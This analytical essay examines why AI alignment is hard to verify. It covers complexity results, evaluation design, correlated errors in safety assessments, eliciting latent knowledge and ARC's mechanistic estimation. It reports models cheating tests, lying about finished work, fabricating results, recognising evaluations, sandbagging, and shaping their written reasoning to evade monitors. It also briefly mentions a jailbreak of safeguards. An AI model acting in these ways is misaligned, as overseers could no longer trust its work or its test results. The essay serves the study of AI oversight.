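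The problem's difficulty depends on the kind of system. For feed-forward networks, which pass signals once from input to output, sound and complete checking is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in NP. If P and NP differ, no fast method works for every such network. For Turing-complete systems, which can carry out any computation given enough time and memory, the problem is undecidable, so no method works for all of them even with unlimited time. This follows from Rice's theorem, which extends the halting result to every property of what programs compute that some programs have and others lack. Agarwal notes that today's language models have fixed context windows and finite numerical precision, so they are not strictly Turing-complete and the NP-hardness result is the relevant one.

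Agarwal also makes an argument about testing, using a toy system that takes a number between 0 and 1 and outputs 1 if the number is above some threshold. The system counts as aligned if the threshold is at most 0.05. Systems with thresholds of 0.04 and 0.06 behave differently only on inputs between those two values, so a tester who tries no input in that range can't tell them apart. This is a problem for anyone who judges a system by its behaviour. But a tester who could read the threshold would know at once whether the system is aligned, so the argument doesn't rule out checking a system by examining its internal workings.

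These results don't settle whether people can check a particular system. If P and NP differ, NP-hardness implies that every fast method will fail on some networks, but a laboratory's own network may not be one of them. Undecidability likewise means that no single procedure works for every system. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, accepts that these worst-case results don't make every restricted system hard to check, but defends them as the right standard for anyone who wants a general guarantee. That seems fair, although a laboratory deciding whether to deploy a model needs to know about that particular model.

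Engineers can also build a system from components with proven properties instead of trying to verify an arbitrary finished one, as Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) propose in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*. In one of their designs, a judging program checks every output and replaces any it rejects with a default it accepts. The system then satisfies the judging program by construction, provided that it always halts. The researchers acknowledge that the main practical difficulty is writing a judging program that captures what people want.

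A system that rewrites itself adds a further problem. Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, accepts that people may be able to verify a fixed system at one moment, but shows that no algorithm can tell in general whether the result will still hold after the next rewrite. Christiano's reply to the halting example works here too, because overseers could permit only rewrites that come with a proof of safety.

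If a program that prints "hello" is too hard to verify, a checker can reject it and ask for a clearer one. Doing the same with an AI system is much harder in practice, because nobody knows how to train a highly capable model that is also easy to verify. Nor has anyone defined alignment precisely enough to prove that such a model has it, so the formal results concern a check that nobody can yet specify.

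### Verifier's law

Even a check that falls far short of a guarantee can be good enough to train on. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, Jason Wei proposes that the easier it is to verify solutions to a task, the easier it is to train AI to solve it. He breaks verifiability down into five conditions: everyone agrees what a good solution is, a check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the result closely tracks the solution's quality, and solutions are easy to rank by quality.

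As evidence, Wei notes that virtually all popular benchmarks of the past ten years meet the first four conditions and that AI has solved most proposed benchmarks. Wei adds that a benchmark that didn't meet those conditions would be hard to popularize. Benchmark results therefore support the claim that AI learns tasks with good checks, but they are weaker evidence about tasks without them.

Two alignment tasks differ greatly in how much easier it is to check an answer than to find one. The first is to find a training method that makes a model less sycophantic (less inclined to tell users what they want to hear), as measured by a benchmark. The second is to produce an overall safety assessment of a new model.

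| Wei's condition | Lowering a sycophancy score | Assessing a new model's safety |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement on what is good | Yes, about the score | No, experts weigh the evidence differently |
| Checks in seconds | No, someone has to train and test a model | No, a mistake may show only after deployment, if ever |
| Many checks at once | Yes, with enough computing power | Hardly, as each assessment needs expert readers |
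| Result tracks quality | Partly | Nobody knows how closely |
| Easy ranking | Yes | Only roughly |

The sycophancy task fails the condition on speed, but this mostly makes progress more expensive. Anthropic has had AI agents work on tasks of this kind and scored each method by how much of the gap between the starting score and a perfect score it closed. More seriously, the score may not measure what people care about. For example, a model could score better by contradicting everybody. Anthropic therefore also tested the best method in a separate audit with longer conversations and on a larger model. Even with such tools, Anthropic calls measuring the success of alignment research "enormously challenging".

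People can sometimes improve a check by preparing for it, as with Wei's examples of an answer key for a mathematics contest and a thorough set of tests for a program. A sycophancy benchmark is similar, since its designers had to decide in advance which replies count as sycophantic. Preparing an answer key for the safety assessment would require already knowing which models are dangerous, which is what the assessment is meant to establish.

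Ranking solutions gives partial feedback, so the condition on ranking matters most for construction problems. Wei notes that where solutions are either right or wrong, developers can still get a continuous score by averaging over many problems. This helps them train a model, but it doesn't help someone looking for one unknown method, who has only one problem to score.

### Numbers, experiments and arguments

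The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in an essay on automating alignment research, classifies research by how people can evaluate it. What he calls "number go up" research has a clear quantitative measure. His standard example is reducing a language model's error in predicting internet text. In alignment, he includes lowering rates of sycophancy or deception.

The next group is ordinary empirical science. Researchers have to decide whether an experiment was well designed and what its results mean, and they can't settle these questions with a single number. They can, however, make and test further predictions, and sometimes use mathematics. Carlsmith thinks people have a good record of judging such work, and he puts much of current alignment research in this group.

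Conceptual research is harder to judge, because people can evaluate it only by thinking and arguing about it. Carlsmith's examples include philosophy and futurism. Within alignment, they include descriptions of how AI might become dangerous and proposals that nobody can test yet. He is wary of relying on human judgement in these areas because disagreements often last. He considers even a safety assessment of an automated alignment researcher partly conceptual, because someone has to combine many kinds of evidence into one estimate of risk.

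Einstein's theory of relativity was a great conceptual advance, but it doesn't count as conceptual research in Carlsmith's sense, because physicists could test it with mathematics and observation. Work can also move from one group to another. Some ideas about AI deception were once purely theoretical, but researchers can now study them in experiments.

One commenter on the essay argued that ordinary science depends on conceptual work more than this grading suggests. The commenter had looked up how long nerve cells take to reabsorb certain neurotransmitters, the chemicals that carry signals between them, and found about 1 millisecond in some sources and about 10 in others. According to the commenter, researchers got the shorter time by measuring how quickly the chemical drifts out of the gap between cells and mistaking this for reabsorption. Repeating both experiments would probably just reproduce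 both figures, so someone has to think of this possibility before anyone can test it.

Carlsmith replied that people could probably test the explanation once an AI had suggested it. The commenter answered that this covers only the suggestions an AI makes. Suppose a researcher asks an AI whether a scientific model lacks a key concept. The researcher can usually check a concept the AI names, but can't verify that nothing is missing if the AI replies that the model looks good. The commenter had already seen language models give such replies about conceptually confused work.

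Carlsmith thinks that getting an AI to raise important considerations is much like getting good suggestions from it in other fields, such as a design that makes models cheaper to train, as long as the AI isn't deliberately holding ideas back. Another participant suggested the modest standard that the AI not be much worse than human researchers at raising these considerations. Commercial pressure may well produce AI that meets this standard. But a missed suggestion can do more harm in safety work. A laboratory still has a working design if its AI overlooks a cheaper one, but it may deploy a dangerous model, believing it has checked the model's safety, if the AI doesn't notice that the safety assessment lacks an important concept.

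## Alignment problems where the danger is an unnoticed error

A laboratory's decision about whether to deploy a new model depends on an overall safety assessment. Bowkis and colleagues define this assessment as an estimate of the probability that the model is not scheming, which means covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective. They want the estimate to be calibrated, so that if assessors give each of a hundred models a 1% chance of scheming, about one of them is scheming. If the model will do alignment research, the assessors also have to estimate whether people could judge that research well enough to assess the model's successor.

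AI companies already publish long safety reports, known as system cards, with their major models, so people know how to carry out the steps of assessing a model's alignment. They choose measurable stand-ins for alignment, run the tests, interpret each result, and combine the results into a verdict. They can make mistakes at any step, and some mistakes are much easier to catch than others.

### From a test to a verdict

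Nobody can measure directly whether a powerful model is aligned, because that would mean giving it a real chance to do serious harm and watching what it did. Researchers instead use proxies, such as honesty tests, probes that read a model's internal activity, and experiments on "model organisms", which are models they have deliberately made to misbehave. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a proxy that OpenAI devised after one of its internal models took part in a hack of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. OpenAI took some of the hardest problems in a hacking benchmark, where a model has to break into a system and retrieve a hidden text called a flag, and planted a second flag in the software that ran the test. A model that went for the second flag had gone outside its assigned task.

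The main risk at this step is choosing a test that a dangerous model would pass. The results don't reveal the mistake, because the test runs properly and produces a plausible number. Outside researchers who would have chosen a different test are the most likely to object, if the company publishes enough detail about the design.

Designers also have to decide what counts as a failure, and this choice can change a score more than a new model would. In one task, Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, asks a model to write an impossible program and checks whether it lies about having finished. *Apollo's GPT-5 evaluations* reports that a stricter definition of deception cut the deception rate on this task from 57% to 2.1%.

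Errors in running the tests are more ordinary. Nineteen days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI revised the model's scores on HealthBench, a test of answers to health questions, because it had misconfigured the evaluation. A setup error also affected the testing of an earlier model, GPT-5.5. In six hours, the UK's AI Security Institute found a method that got harmful answers to every malicious hacking request OpenAI supplied. OpenAI then strengthened the safeguards, but the version it gave the institute had a configuration problem, so the institute couldn't verify that the final safeguards worked.

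Anyone with enough access can catch such errors by rerunning the test, and AI can help. OpenAI tested GPT-5.5 on 41 real bugs from its research experiments. Each bug had taken experienced researchers hours or days to fix, and the model's median score was 50.5%. But people probably look harder for a bug when a score is surprisingly bad than when it is good, so bugs that make a model look better are more likely to go unnoticed.

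The interpretation of test results is harder to check. GPT-6 Astra never went for the planted flag, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so in 55% of attempts. Training may have taught Astra to stay within its task, or Astra may have recognised the test. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious* points out that in about half of the attempts, the reasoning Astra wrote before acting discussed how someone would grade it. The improvement was smaller where the test looked like everyday work. Astra misbehaved between a third and half as often as Sol in simulated workplaces, and was flagged for serious misbehaviour about half as often in simulated coding tasks.

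The post argues that this pattern is hard to explain unless OpenAI suppressed particular misbehaviours and left their cause in place. That claim is too strong, because a model that had improved generally, and most of all on the problem its developers had worked on hardest, would produce similar numbers. Six days after publication, OpenAI itself added the caution that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. Two competent experts can disagree about what a result of zero failures means, and rerunning the test won't settle the disagreement.

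Results like this are getting harder to interpret. Apollo looked for written signs that OpenAI's models recognised they were in an alignment test, and found them in 11.7% of samples from GPT-5.3 Codex, 17.3% from GPT-5.4 and 22.1% from GPT-5.5. Forkast gives 41.1% for Astra when it reasons at length, though the conditions may have differed. GPT-5.5 was the first OpenAI model that never deliberately underperformed in Apollo's tests for that behaviour. This is less reassuring because, in one of those tests, the model showed signs of recognising the test in 52% of the relevant samples, sometimes calling it a "sandbagging/deception eval".

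The last step is to combine everything, and some mistakes here are clerical. Anthropic (2026) corrected its system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 because the summary gave the alignment risk as "low" and the body as "very low". A careful reader could find that by comparing two passages. A mistake that is much harder to notice is counting several results as separate evidence when they would all fail for the same reason. Each result could look fine on its own, so a reviewer would have to know what every result depends on.

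### Ten papers and one assumption

Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten research papers, each with evidence that the next AI agent isn't scheming. If each paper has a one-in-ten chance of being wrong and their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion.

Now suppose that all ten papers rely on one assumption, such as a certain theory of how AI assistants acquire their personalities. If the assumption has a 5% chance of being false, and all ten papers are wrong when it is, the chance that they are all wrong is at least 5%, which is 500 million times higher than before.

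The individual papers need not be any worse. Let q be the chance that a paper is wrong for reasons of its own when the assumption is true. To keep each paper's total chance of error at 10%,

0.05 + 0.95 × q = 0.10

so q is about 0.053. The chance that all ten are wrong is then

0.05 + 0.95 × q¹⁰

where the second term is less than one in a trillion. Someone who audited the papers one at a time would expect the same error rate in both cases, and adding an eleventh paper with the same assumption would achieve almost nothing. As protection against everything being wrong at once, the ten papers are worth about 1.3 independent ones.

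Real evidence has many such links. AI agents may share weights, training data and the reward model that scored their work. Human reviewers share biases, and a whole field may share methods and concepts. Some links can't be found by comparing results two at a time. For example, after two coins are tossed, one can ask whether the first is heads, whether the second is heads, and whether the two match. The answer to one question gives no information about either of the others, but any two answers determine the third.

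Links can also appear suddenly. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of an agent that learns *gradient hacking*, or manipulating its own training. Every paper that assumed the agent couldn't do this would fail together, even though the assumption had been true of all earlier agents.

### Why unnoticed errors could be enough

Bowkis and colleagues set aside sabotage by the agents and the case where nobody finds an alignment method, and argue that automated alignment research could still lead people to deploy a dangerous model.

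A safety assessment depends on judgements about what a result on a weak model implies about a strong one, how much the evidence overlaps, and which research directions deserve more effort. Bowkis and colleagues think people get such judgements systematically wrong. Their example is that physicists believed for much of the nineteenth century, without good evidence, that a medium called the luminiferous aether carried light. They argue that agents trained on human judgements will acquire the same flaws, and that reviewers with those flaws are unlikely to notice.

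Physics recovered because experiments eventually exposed the mistake. Most sciences correct bad judgements this way, though it works less well in fields such as psychology, where hypotheses are hard to test. In alignment, people may discover that an assessment was over-optimistic only after a misaligned system is deployed, when it is too late to correct anything. Bowkis and colleagues conclude that agents have to make these judgements reliably the first time. Training on human approval can't ensure that, because people also approve of wrong answers.

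The argument so far applies to human researchers too. Bowkis and colleagues' claim that automation makes things worse depends on AI-made errors being harder to spot, and they give several reasons to think they are. The most important is that training on human approval removes the errors reviewers notice and leaves the others. *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails*, an essay about such training in general, adds that this happens even with weak models, since people overlook problems all the time.

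Some invented numbers show how misleading the result could be. Suppose that a hundred papers contain ten obvious errors and ten subtle ones, and that reviewers catch 90% of the obvious errors and 10% of the subtle ones. They find ten errors and miss ten. Then suppose that training removes each kind of error in proportion to how often reviewers catch it, so that the next hundred papers contain one obvious error and nine subtle ones. Reviewers now find about two errors and miss about eight. The errors they know about have fallen by 82%, but the ones they miss have fallen by only 18%. (This is the mild version, in which training creates no new errors. If agents also learn to be persuasive, the number that reviewers miss could rise.)

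AI agents may also make mistakes that no human would think to look for. An agent might save a test for scheming as "scheming_test.py", where the model being tested can see the file name. A reviewer could spot this, but models can pick up much subtler clues about who wrote a text, so information may leak in ways that people wouldn't check. Agents also produce more work than people can read carefully, and they tend to make the same errors as one another more often than human researchers do. Eventually they may rely on concepts that people can't understand.

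People currently define most measures of alignment. Once agents start inventing measures for other agents to improve, a flaw in one of these measures would pass into all the later research that used it.

Bowkis and colleagues cite two figures as evidence that models already produce bad work that looks good. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 lied about having finished in 29% of samples. The second figure comes from Apollo's impossible coding task, where GPT-5's result had depended heavily on the choice of definition. Even so, it is a bad sign that GPT-5.5 did worse than GPT-5.4 (7%) and GPT-5.3 Codex (10%). GPT-5.5 showed no deception on Apollo's other tests for covert behaviour.

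Other models mostly do better. Claude Mythos Preview cheated on 37.5% of impossible coding problems, and on 20% when instructed not to, according to *Section 4a*, an online summary of part of Anthropic's system card for the model. Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 gave dishonest summaries of its code in 4.6% of cases in one test, compared with 65.2% for the older Claude Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic monitored Claude Opus 5 inside the company and found attempts to get around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of the model's responses.

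OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 was more inclined than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what users intended. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* puts GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of serious misbehaviour on real coding tasks from OpenAI's staff at about 1 in 400, and OpenAI's examples include made-up research results. GPT-6 Astra then roughly halved the number of flags for such misbehaviour in a simulation with more than 54,000 tasks.

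These rates count only errors that somebody caught, so they don't measure the unnoticed errors that Bowkis and colleagues fear most. The rates would fall if agents were becoming reliable, but also if training were removing only the visible errors. Bowkis and colleagues make a good case that a safety assessment could be badly wrong without anyone noticing, but they don't estimate how often this would happen. Carlsmith's optimism about judging empirical research doesn't settle the question either, because he is less optimistic about the final judgement that combines the evidence.

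### Screening the training data

Developers also have to decide what data to train a model on. They might remove descriptions of safety tests, for example, so that the model doesn't recognise those tests later. The procedure is simple, since a developer can write down what to exclude, run a filter over the data and inspect a sample of what remains.

Filtering errors are hard to notice in a large collection. Suppose a collection has a billion documents, and a thousand of them describe a safety test. A filter that catches 99% of these leaves ten, and a sample of ten thousand documents from the filtered collection would almost certainly contain none of them. If the filter also flags one harmless document in a thousand, it flags about a million, too many for anyone to read to check whether it is working. Even a perfect reader who judged each document separately could miss what a model would learn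 from all of them together.

A developer may not discover a screening failure even after testing the finished model. The AI Security Institute tested how well models do mathematics without writing out their reasoning, an ability that would help a model hide its plans. GPT-6 Astra got half the answers right on tasks of up to about 30 minutes, nearly eight times as long as its closest competitor could manage. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious* notes that Astra may have seen and memorised the problems during training, although it considers a change in architecture a more likely explanation. It raises a similar doubt about a test of whether monitors can follow Astra's reasoning, because the paper describing that test and part of the test itself were public before Astra's training data ended.

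If the problems got into the training data, the screening failed and the mathematics result overstates a dangerous ability; otherwise, the result is a real warning. Outsiders can't tell which, because they can't search the data. OpenAI could look for exact copies, but a paraphrase or translation would be harder to find.

### Where the remedies run out

The obvious remedy for shared errors is to use methods that fail for different reasons. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) applies this idea, which safety engineers call defence in depth, to alignment techniques. Every technique may fail under some conditions. For example, monitoring a model's internal activity for dangerous behaviour may fail if that behaviour has no stable representation there. Combining techniques protects against an attack only if at least one of them doesn't share the weakness that defeats the rest.

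Methods that look different can still share a weakness. A company might test a model's behaviour and also monitor its written reasoning, but a model that recognises tests and controls what it writes could defeat both. OpenAI found that Astra had more control over its written reasoning than Sol and was less likely to include incriminating information in it. When researchers instructed Astra to underperform on tests without being detected, Astra succeeded. The monitoring is therefore weaker support for the test results than it looks, although this doesn't mean that Astra underperforms of its own accord.

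Adversarial review gives someone the job of finding errors. Bowkis and colleagues propose exercises in which one team uses an agent to hide errors in a collection of papers and another team, also with AI help, tries to find them. This would show which kinds of error get past which kinds of review. However, the exercises can only test errors that someone can imagine, and as with Leike's damaged answers, planted errors may be easier to find than real ones. In more elaborate versions of adversarial review, AI systems debate each other in front of a judge, but these still need a way to combine conclusions that depend on one another.

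Pre-registration, which is common in drug trials, means writing down in advance what the researchers will measure and what would count as failure. It would stop a company from choosing the more favorable definition after seeing the results. This matters because the two definitions in Apollo's coding task differed so much. But the stricter definition may have been the better one, in which case a company that had registered the other would have had to report a misleading 57%. Committing to a test in advance doesn't show whether a dangerous model would pass it.

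One can also try to model the dependence itself, for example with the Bayesian belief networks that Bowkis and colleagues mention. These are diagrams of how conclusions depend on assumptions and on each other, with probabilities attached. In the example of the ten papers, such a diagram would have the shared assumption at the top and would show that the risk is about 5% rather than one in ten billion. But the 5% is a guess. If the right figure is 20%, the papers have a 20% chance of all being wrong, however carefully the rest of the diagram is drawn. The diagram will also leave out any assumption that nobody has thought of.

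Another idea is to reduce the evidence to an amount that people could read in full. An agent could pick out the few most important papers, though people would then have to trust its choice. Or it could run a few new studies designed to capture what the whole collection had established. Bowkis and colleagues suggest scoring these studies by how well a second agent can predict the original conclusions from them. But if the original papers were all wrong for the same reason, the new studies might score well by reproducing the mistake.

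### Learning from failures

Other industries also depend on safety judgements that could be disastrously wrong. Nuclear and aerospace engineers set out explicit arguments for why a design is safe, have independent reviewers challenge those arguments, and assume that complex systems will fail in ways that no individual predicts. Some projects succeed the first time, and Carlsmith, who calls the central problem of alignment "generalization without room for mistakes", gives the moon landing as an example. He also points out that he can be confident his best friend wouldn't kill him given the chance, though the friend has never had one.

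The usual answer is that these fields can learn from their failures. After a plane crash, investigators can find the cause and airlines can fix the other planes. Charlie Griffin's *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* (2026) describes this as a trade-off between how safe a test is and how directly it measures what matters. A drug developer can start with cells in a dish, which is safe but may reveal little about patients. Giving the drug to patients is much more informative, but some may die. For alignment, the most direct test would be to deploy a misaligned superintelligence, which might leave nobody able to use the result.

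Griffin contrasts this with research on making AI more capable. A developer who wants a model to make money can let it trade with a virtual wallet, then with a real one, and then have it run a company. Each test is riskier than the last, but the developer can try again after a failure at any stage. The moon landing also had stages. Two months before it, the crew of Apollo 10 rehearsed nearly everything except the landing. The moon's gravity was the same during the rehearsal, but an AI model may behave differently if it recognises that it is in a rehearsal.

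Alignment researchers do get some feedback of this kind. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI tightened its controls on training and testing and built a new test, much as an airline might after a near miss. Griffin acknowledges that one of the main disagreements is over how far such lessons carry over to more capable models. One reader of Griffin's note is encouraged that progress has so far been fast but continuous, with smaller gaps between successive models. *All technical alignment plans are steps in the dark* argues that researchers lack critical feedback whichever alignment plan they follow, and have to hope that their solutions will generalise. It recommends that they make these leaps much smaller and learn how to iterate on the full problem.

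Carlsmith adds that a model behaving safely the first time it has a real opportunity to do harm is meaningful evidence that the developers' approach works, although each more capable model is a new test. Smaller gaps between successive models should help with flaws that first cause visible misbehaviour in a weaker model, but much less with flaws that appear only once a model is capable enough to hide them.

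## Methods still sought for supervising systems that know more than people

Flaws that a model can hide would be less of a threat if developers could get the model to report what it knows. Nobody has found a training method that reliably does this once a model understands more than its trainers, so finding one is a construction problem. It belongs to *scalable oversight*, the search for ways that people or weaker systems can supervise AI on work they couldn't judge unaided. Researchers working on two approaches, eliciting latent knowledge and debate between AI systems, have left an unusually clear record of what they proposed and why it failed.

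### The diamond in the vault

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) presents the problem with an imaginary vault that protects a diamond. The vault has a camera and too many locks, sensors and other devices for its owner to operate, so an AI operates them. The AI considers many possible sequences of actions. Its *predictor* forecasts what the camera would show after each sequence, the owner rates the forecasts, and the AI carries out the sequence with the best rating.

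Some sequences end with the camera showing a safe diamond because someone has put a picture in front of the lens. The owner would rate that forecast highly. Adding cameras would help for a while, but it would put the owner in an arms race with the vault's own AI.

To forecast the picture correctly, though, the predictor has to take account of the tampering, so the information must be somewhere inside it. Christiano and his co-authors therefore add a *reporter*, which reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" The owner can train it on situations simple enough for people to be sure of the answers, and hope that it also answers honestly in harder ones. (Weak-to-strong supervision, in which a weaker supervisor trains a stronger model, relies on a similar hope.)

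Two different reporters would get a perfect score in this training. The *direct translator* reports what the predictor's internal state implies about the diamond. The *human simulator* works out what a person would conclude from the forecast video and reports that. In every training case the person is right, so the two reporters give identical answers and training does not favour either. Their answers differ only when a theft is too well hidden for anyone to detect, in which case the direct translator reports that the diamond is gone and the human simulator reports that it is safe. If the trainers get even a few answers wrong, training favours the human simulator, because it reproduces their mistakes.

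One could try to get better training answers by having a person operate the vault, tamper with the camera on purpose, and then tell the reporter what really happened. If the software has a hundred flaws that a person could exploit, the operator might use number 9 while someone watching thinks only of numbers 12, 17 and 90, finds no sign of them, and concludes that all is well. A reporter that imitates this watcher gets the answer wrong, but one that imitates a watcher who checks all hundred flaws gets it right. That second reporter would still miss an attack that depends on physics no human knows.

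### Penalties that seemed to favour honesty

If their answers can't separate the two reporters, perhaps their inner workings can. Training can minimise

(errors in the answers) + λ × (penalty)

where λ sets how much the penalty counts. Since neither reporter makes errors in training, training would favour whichever has the lower penalty. The difficulty is to find a penalty that is always lower for the direct translator.

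Penalising complexity could favour the direct translator over the human simulator, but it may fail on larger predictors, which are the ones people most need it for. The human simulator has to contain a model of how people understand the world, whereas the direct translator needs only a sort of dictionary between the predictor's concepts and human ones. But the dictionary may grow with the predictor, while the model of human understanding doesn't. Suppose, with invented figures, that the human simulator needs 10 million parameters and the dictionary needs one for every hundred in the predictor. With a predictor of 100 million parameters, the dictionary needs 1 million, so the penalty favours the direct translator. With a predictor of 10 billion, the dictionary needs 100 million, so the penalty favours the human simulator.

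Another idea is to penalise computation time. The direct translator can reuse the predictor's computation of what happened in the vault, while the human simulator has to start from the video and reproduce a person's reasoning. Again, this advantage may disappear with a large enough predictor. If the predictor has ten trillion internal variables, the direct translator may have to read a great many of them to answer even a simple question, while simulating a person's reasoning takes the same amount of computation as before. Christiano and colleagues found this refutation less discouraging than their earlier ones, because a carefully chosen set of training cases might make human-style reasoning slow enough for the direct translator to be faster.

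They also considered penalizing the reporter for how much of the predictor's calculation it waits for. The predictor presumably works out what happens to the diamond before what the camera shows, so an honest reporter could answer early. The counterexample is a careful robber who first rigs the camera and will take the diamond only if nobody can notice. Once the camera is rigged, people are certain to think the diamond is safe, but it is not yet certain whether the robber will take it. A bad reporter could answer "safe" as soon as either the diamond is sure to be safe or people are sure to believe it is. It would often answer sooner than an honest reporter, and would miss the theft.

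### Proposing and breaking

Christiano and colleagues describe their method as a game between a builder and a breaker. The builder proposes a training strategy. The breaker describes a situation in which the strategy would produce a bad reporter, and the builder can try to show that the situation is impossible. The situation can be very unlikely as long as it is possible, because the researchers want a strategy that works no matter how a model turns out to think. They fear that a strategy that works on human-level AI could fail soon afterwards, leaving too little time to find another.

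The game lets researchers reject many strategies on paper in the time it would take to run one experiment. The rejections are fairly reliable, since a single clear counterexample is enough. Surviving every known counterexample is much weaker evidence that a strategy works, just as a designer's failure to break their own cipher is weak evidence that it is secure.

In early 2022, Christiano's organisation, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), offered prizes for strategies for eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), which means getting a model to report what it knows. According to ARC's *Prizes for ELK proposals*, a strategy that handled all the counterexamples described so far would earn between $5,000 and $50,000. ARC's *ELK prize results* reports 197 proposals, of which 32 won prizes and 24 received honourable mentions, for a total of $274,000. ARC also had counterexamples to the main families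 of proposals, including those that won.

If none of the 197 proposals works, the list of known counterexamples had a false-acceptance rate of about 16%. Suppose one proposal in a thousand would work. Then, by the formula for searching with an imperfect checker, a proposal that passes such a list has about a 0.6% chance of being right. The entrants designed their proposals to get past the list, but anyone else working seriously on the problem would do the same.

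One winner imagined a robber who raises a screen in front of the camera in one second, then tries again in half a second, then a quarter, and so on. On the tenth attempt, the screen goes up between two frames and the camera misses it. The human simulator would report a theft nine times and then report that the diamond was safe, although the tenth attempt barely differed from the ninth. This suggests penalising a reporter if its answers change abruptly when the predictor's state has hardly changed. ARC replied that the predictor might store its knowledge as something like sentences, where adding "not" is a tiny change that reverses the meaning. An honest reporter would then have to change its answers abruptly as well.

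A larger group of winners proposed rewarding the reporter if its answers helped another AI with some task. But the reporter could pass useful information to the other AI in code. People can't check its answers about things the camera doesn't show, so those answers could carry a message whether or not they were true.

ARC was surprised by how many entrants had the same ideas, most of which it had already considered. The contest therefore covered far fewer ideas than 197 independent attempts would have.

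Christiano and colleagues think the game gives partial feedback. At first they thought the main difficulty was finding any training objective that preferred the direct translator. Several of their penalties did this in the simplest cases, which left them with more specific technical problems. A counterexample can show a builder what to fix, but it doesn't give a score. Nobody could say whether a strategy that failed on the fifth counterexample was closer to working than one that failed on the first.

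A solution would also be hard to recognise. The model must never give an answer when it unambiguously knows a better one, but Christiano and colleagues admit that they have no formal definition of knowing. They manage without one because the counterexamples so far are clear-cut. If a predictor correctly forecasts the image on a fake screen because it has represented the screen, most people would agree that it knows about the screen. A strategy that handled all the clear-cut cases would be ready for experiments but not yet proven to be a solution.

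In December 2021 they hoped that within a year they would either make significant progress or clearly understand why the problem was hard. Christiano thought there was perhaps an even chance that a solution covering the worst case was possible.

### Explaining a network instead of questioning it

ARC then moved to the more basic question of what it would take to explain why a neural network behaves as it does. Suppose researchers could show that the predictor normally forecasts a picture of a diamond because a diamond is in front of the camera. They might then notice when it forecasts the same picture for another reason, without having to trust a reporter. ARC calls this *mechanistic anomaly detection*.

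The proposed explanations are *heuristic arguments*, which are less certain than proofs. They rest on the presumption that two things are unrelated until someone finds a reason to think otherwise. The Alignment Research Center said that making this "presumption of independence" precise was central to its approach to eliciting latent knowledge.

The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, one researcher's personal account, gives the example of estimating what share of the whole numbers up to 2³⁰ (about a billion) have an even number of prime factors. Suppose someone checks 1,000 of them at random and finds that 520 do. An opinion pollster would estimate 52%. A heuristic argument could instead start by presuming that the share is one half and that the result for one number is no guide to any other. The 1,000 results would then raise the estimated count by only 20.

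Training shapes a model to do well on the inputs that people check, which may include fooling them, so good behaviour on those inputs may be poor evidence about its behaviour on other inputs. ARC therefore wants *mechanistic* estimates, which never assume that unseen behaviour resembles the behaviour already seen. Such an estimate presumes that some things are independent, and it can be badly wrong if they are connected. ARC is betting that there is always a reason for the connection, and that someone who finds the reason can use it to correct the estimate.

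In 2025 this became a more definite conjecture, the *matching sampling principle*. It holds that for any type of network and any degree of precision, some mechanistic method estimates average behaviour at least as efficiently as running the network on random inputs. Performance here is averaged over random networks of that type. Eric Neyman wrote on the Alignment Research Center's blog that the year's conceptual and theoretical progress was the fastest he had seen since first interning there in 2022.

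Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, established an important case. An MLP, or multilayer perceptron, is a simple network in which every unit in one layer feeds every unit in the next. Given a network with random weights, the task is to estimate its average output over random inputs. For a typical error of ε, sampling takes about 1/ε² runs. Each run takes about n² operations per layer, where n is the number of units in a layer, so the total is proportional to

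n² / ε²

The new method needs only a number of operations proportional to

n / ε²

for networks of fixed depth and small enough ε. It doesn't run any inputs through the network. It starts from the known distribution of the inputs and calculates how each layer changes the mean, the variances and the correlations between units. For more precision it also tracks *cumulants* of higher order, which measure how far a distribution departs from the normal bell curve.

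The theorem covers only networks whose activation functions, the simple operations that units apply to their inputs, are polynomials, but the experiments used a more common kind. In networks 256 units wide, the best versions of the method beat sampling by a factor of about 1,000 with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 with four. With eight, the most detailed version did worse than sampling. The method was especially good at rare events. With roughly the computation needed for 5,695 samples, it estimated the probability of events that happen about once in 570,000 runs, with an error below 30%. Ordinary sampling with that much computation would usually produce no such event. One would want this ability for a model that tampers with the camera once in a million situations.

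However, a random network has no latent knowledge to elicit, and Wu and colleagues have no good guarantees for trained networks. When they used their method to train a small network to imitate another, it was slightly less efficient than ordinary training, perhaps because the network became less random as it learned. They suggest treating a trained network as partly structured and partly random, but nobody has worked out how. *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* extends the approach, but only to other random problems, such as counting the solutions of random logical formulas.

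A trained network could also be impossible to understand from its finished weights. Most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that studying its code reveals only what it does with each input. If training could scramble a network like this, studying the finished network would be hopeless, so the Alignment Research Center (ARC) plans to watch the training and record each structure as it forms. According to ARC's account, its researchers don't yet fully understand even one non-trivial example of using structure to improve an estimate, and continued failure to find one would be a serious warning. Nobody has managed to state mechanistic anomaly detection as a precise conjecture either.

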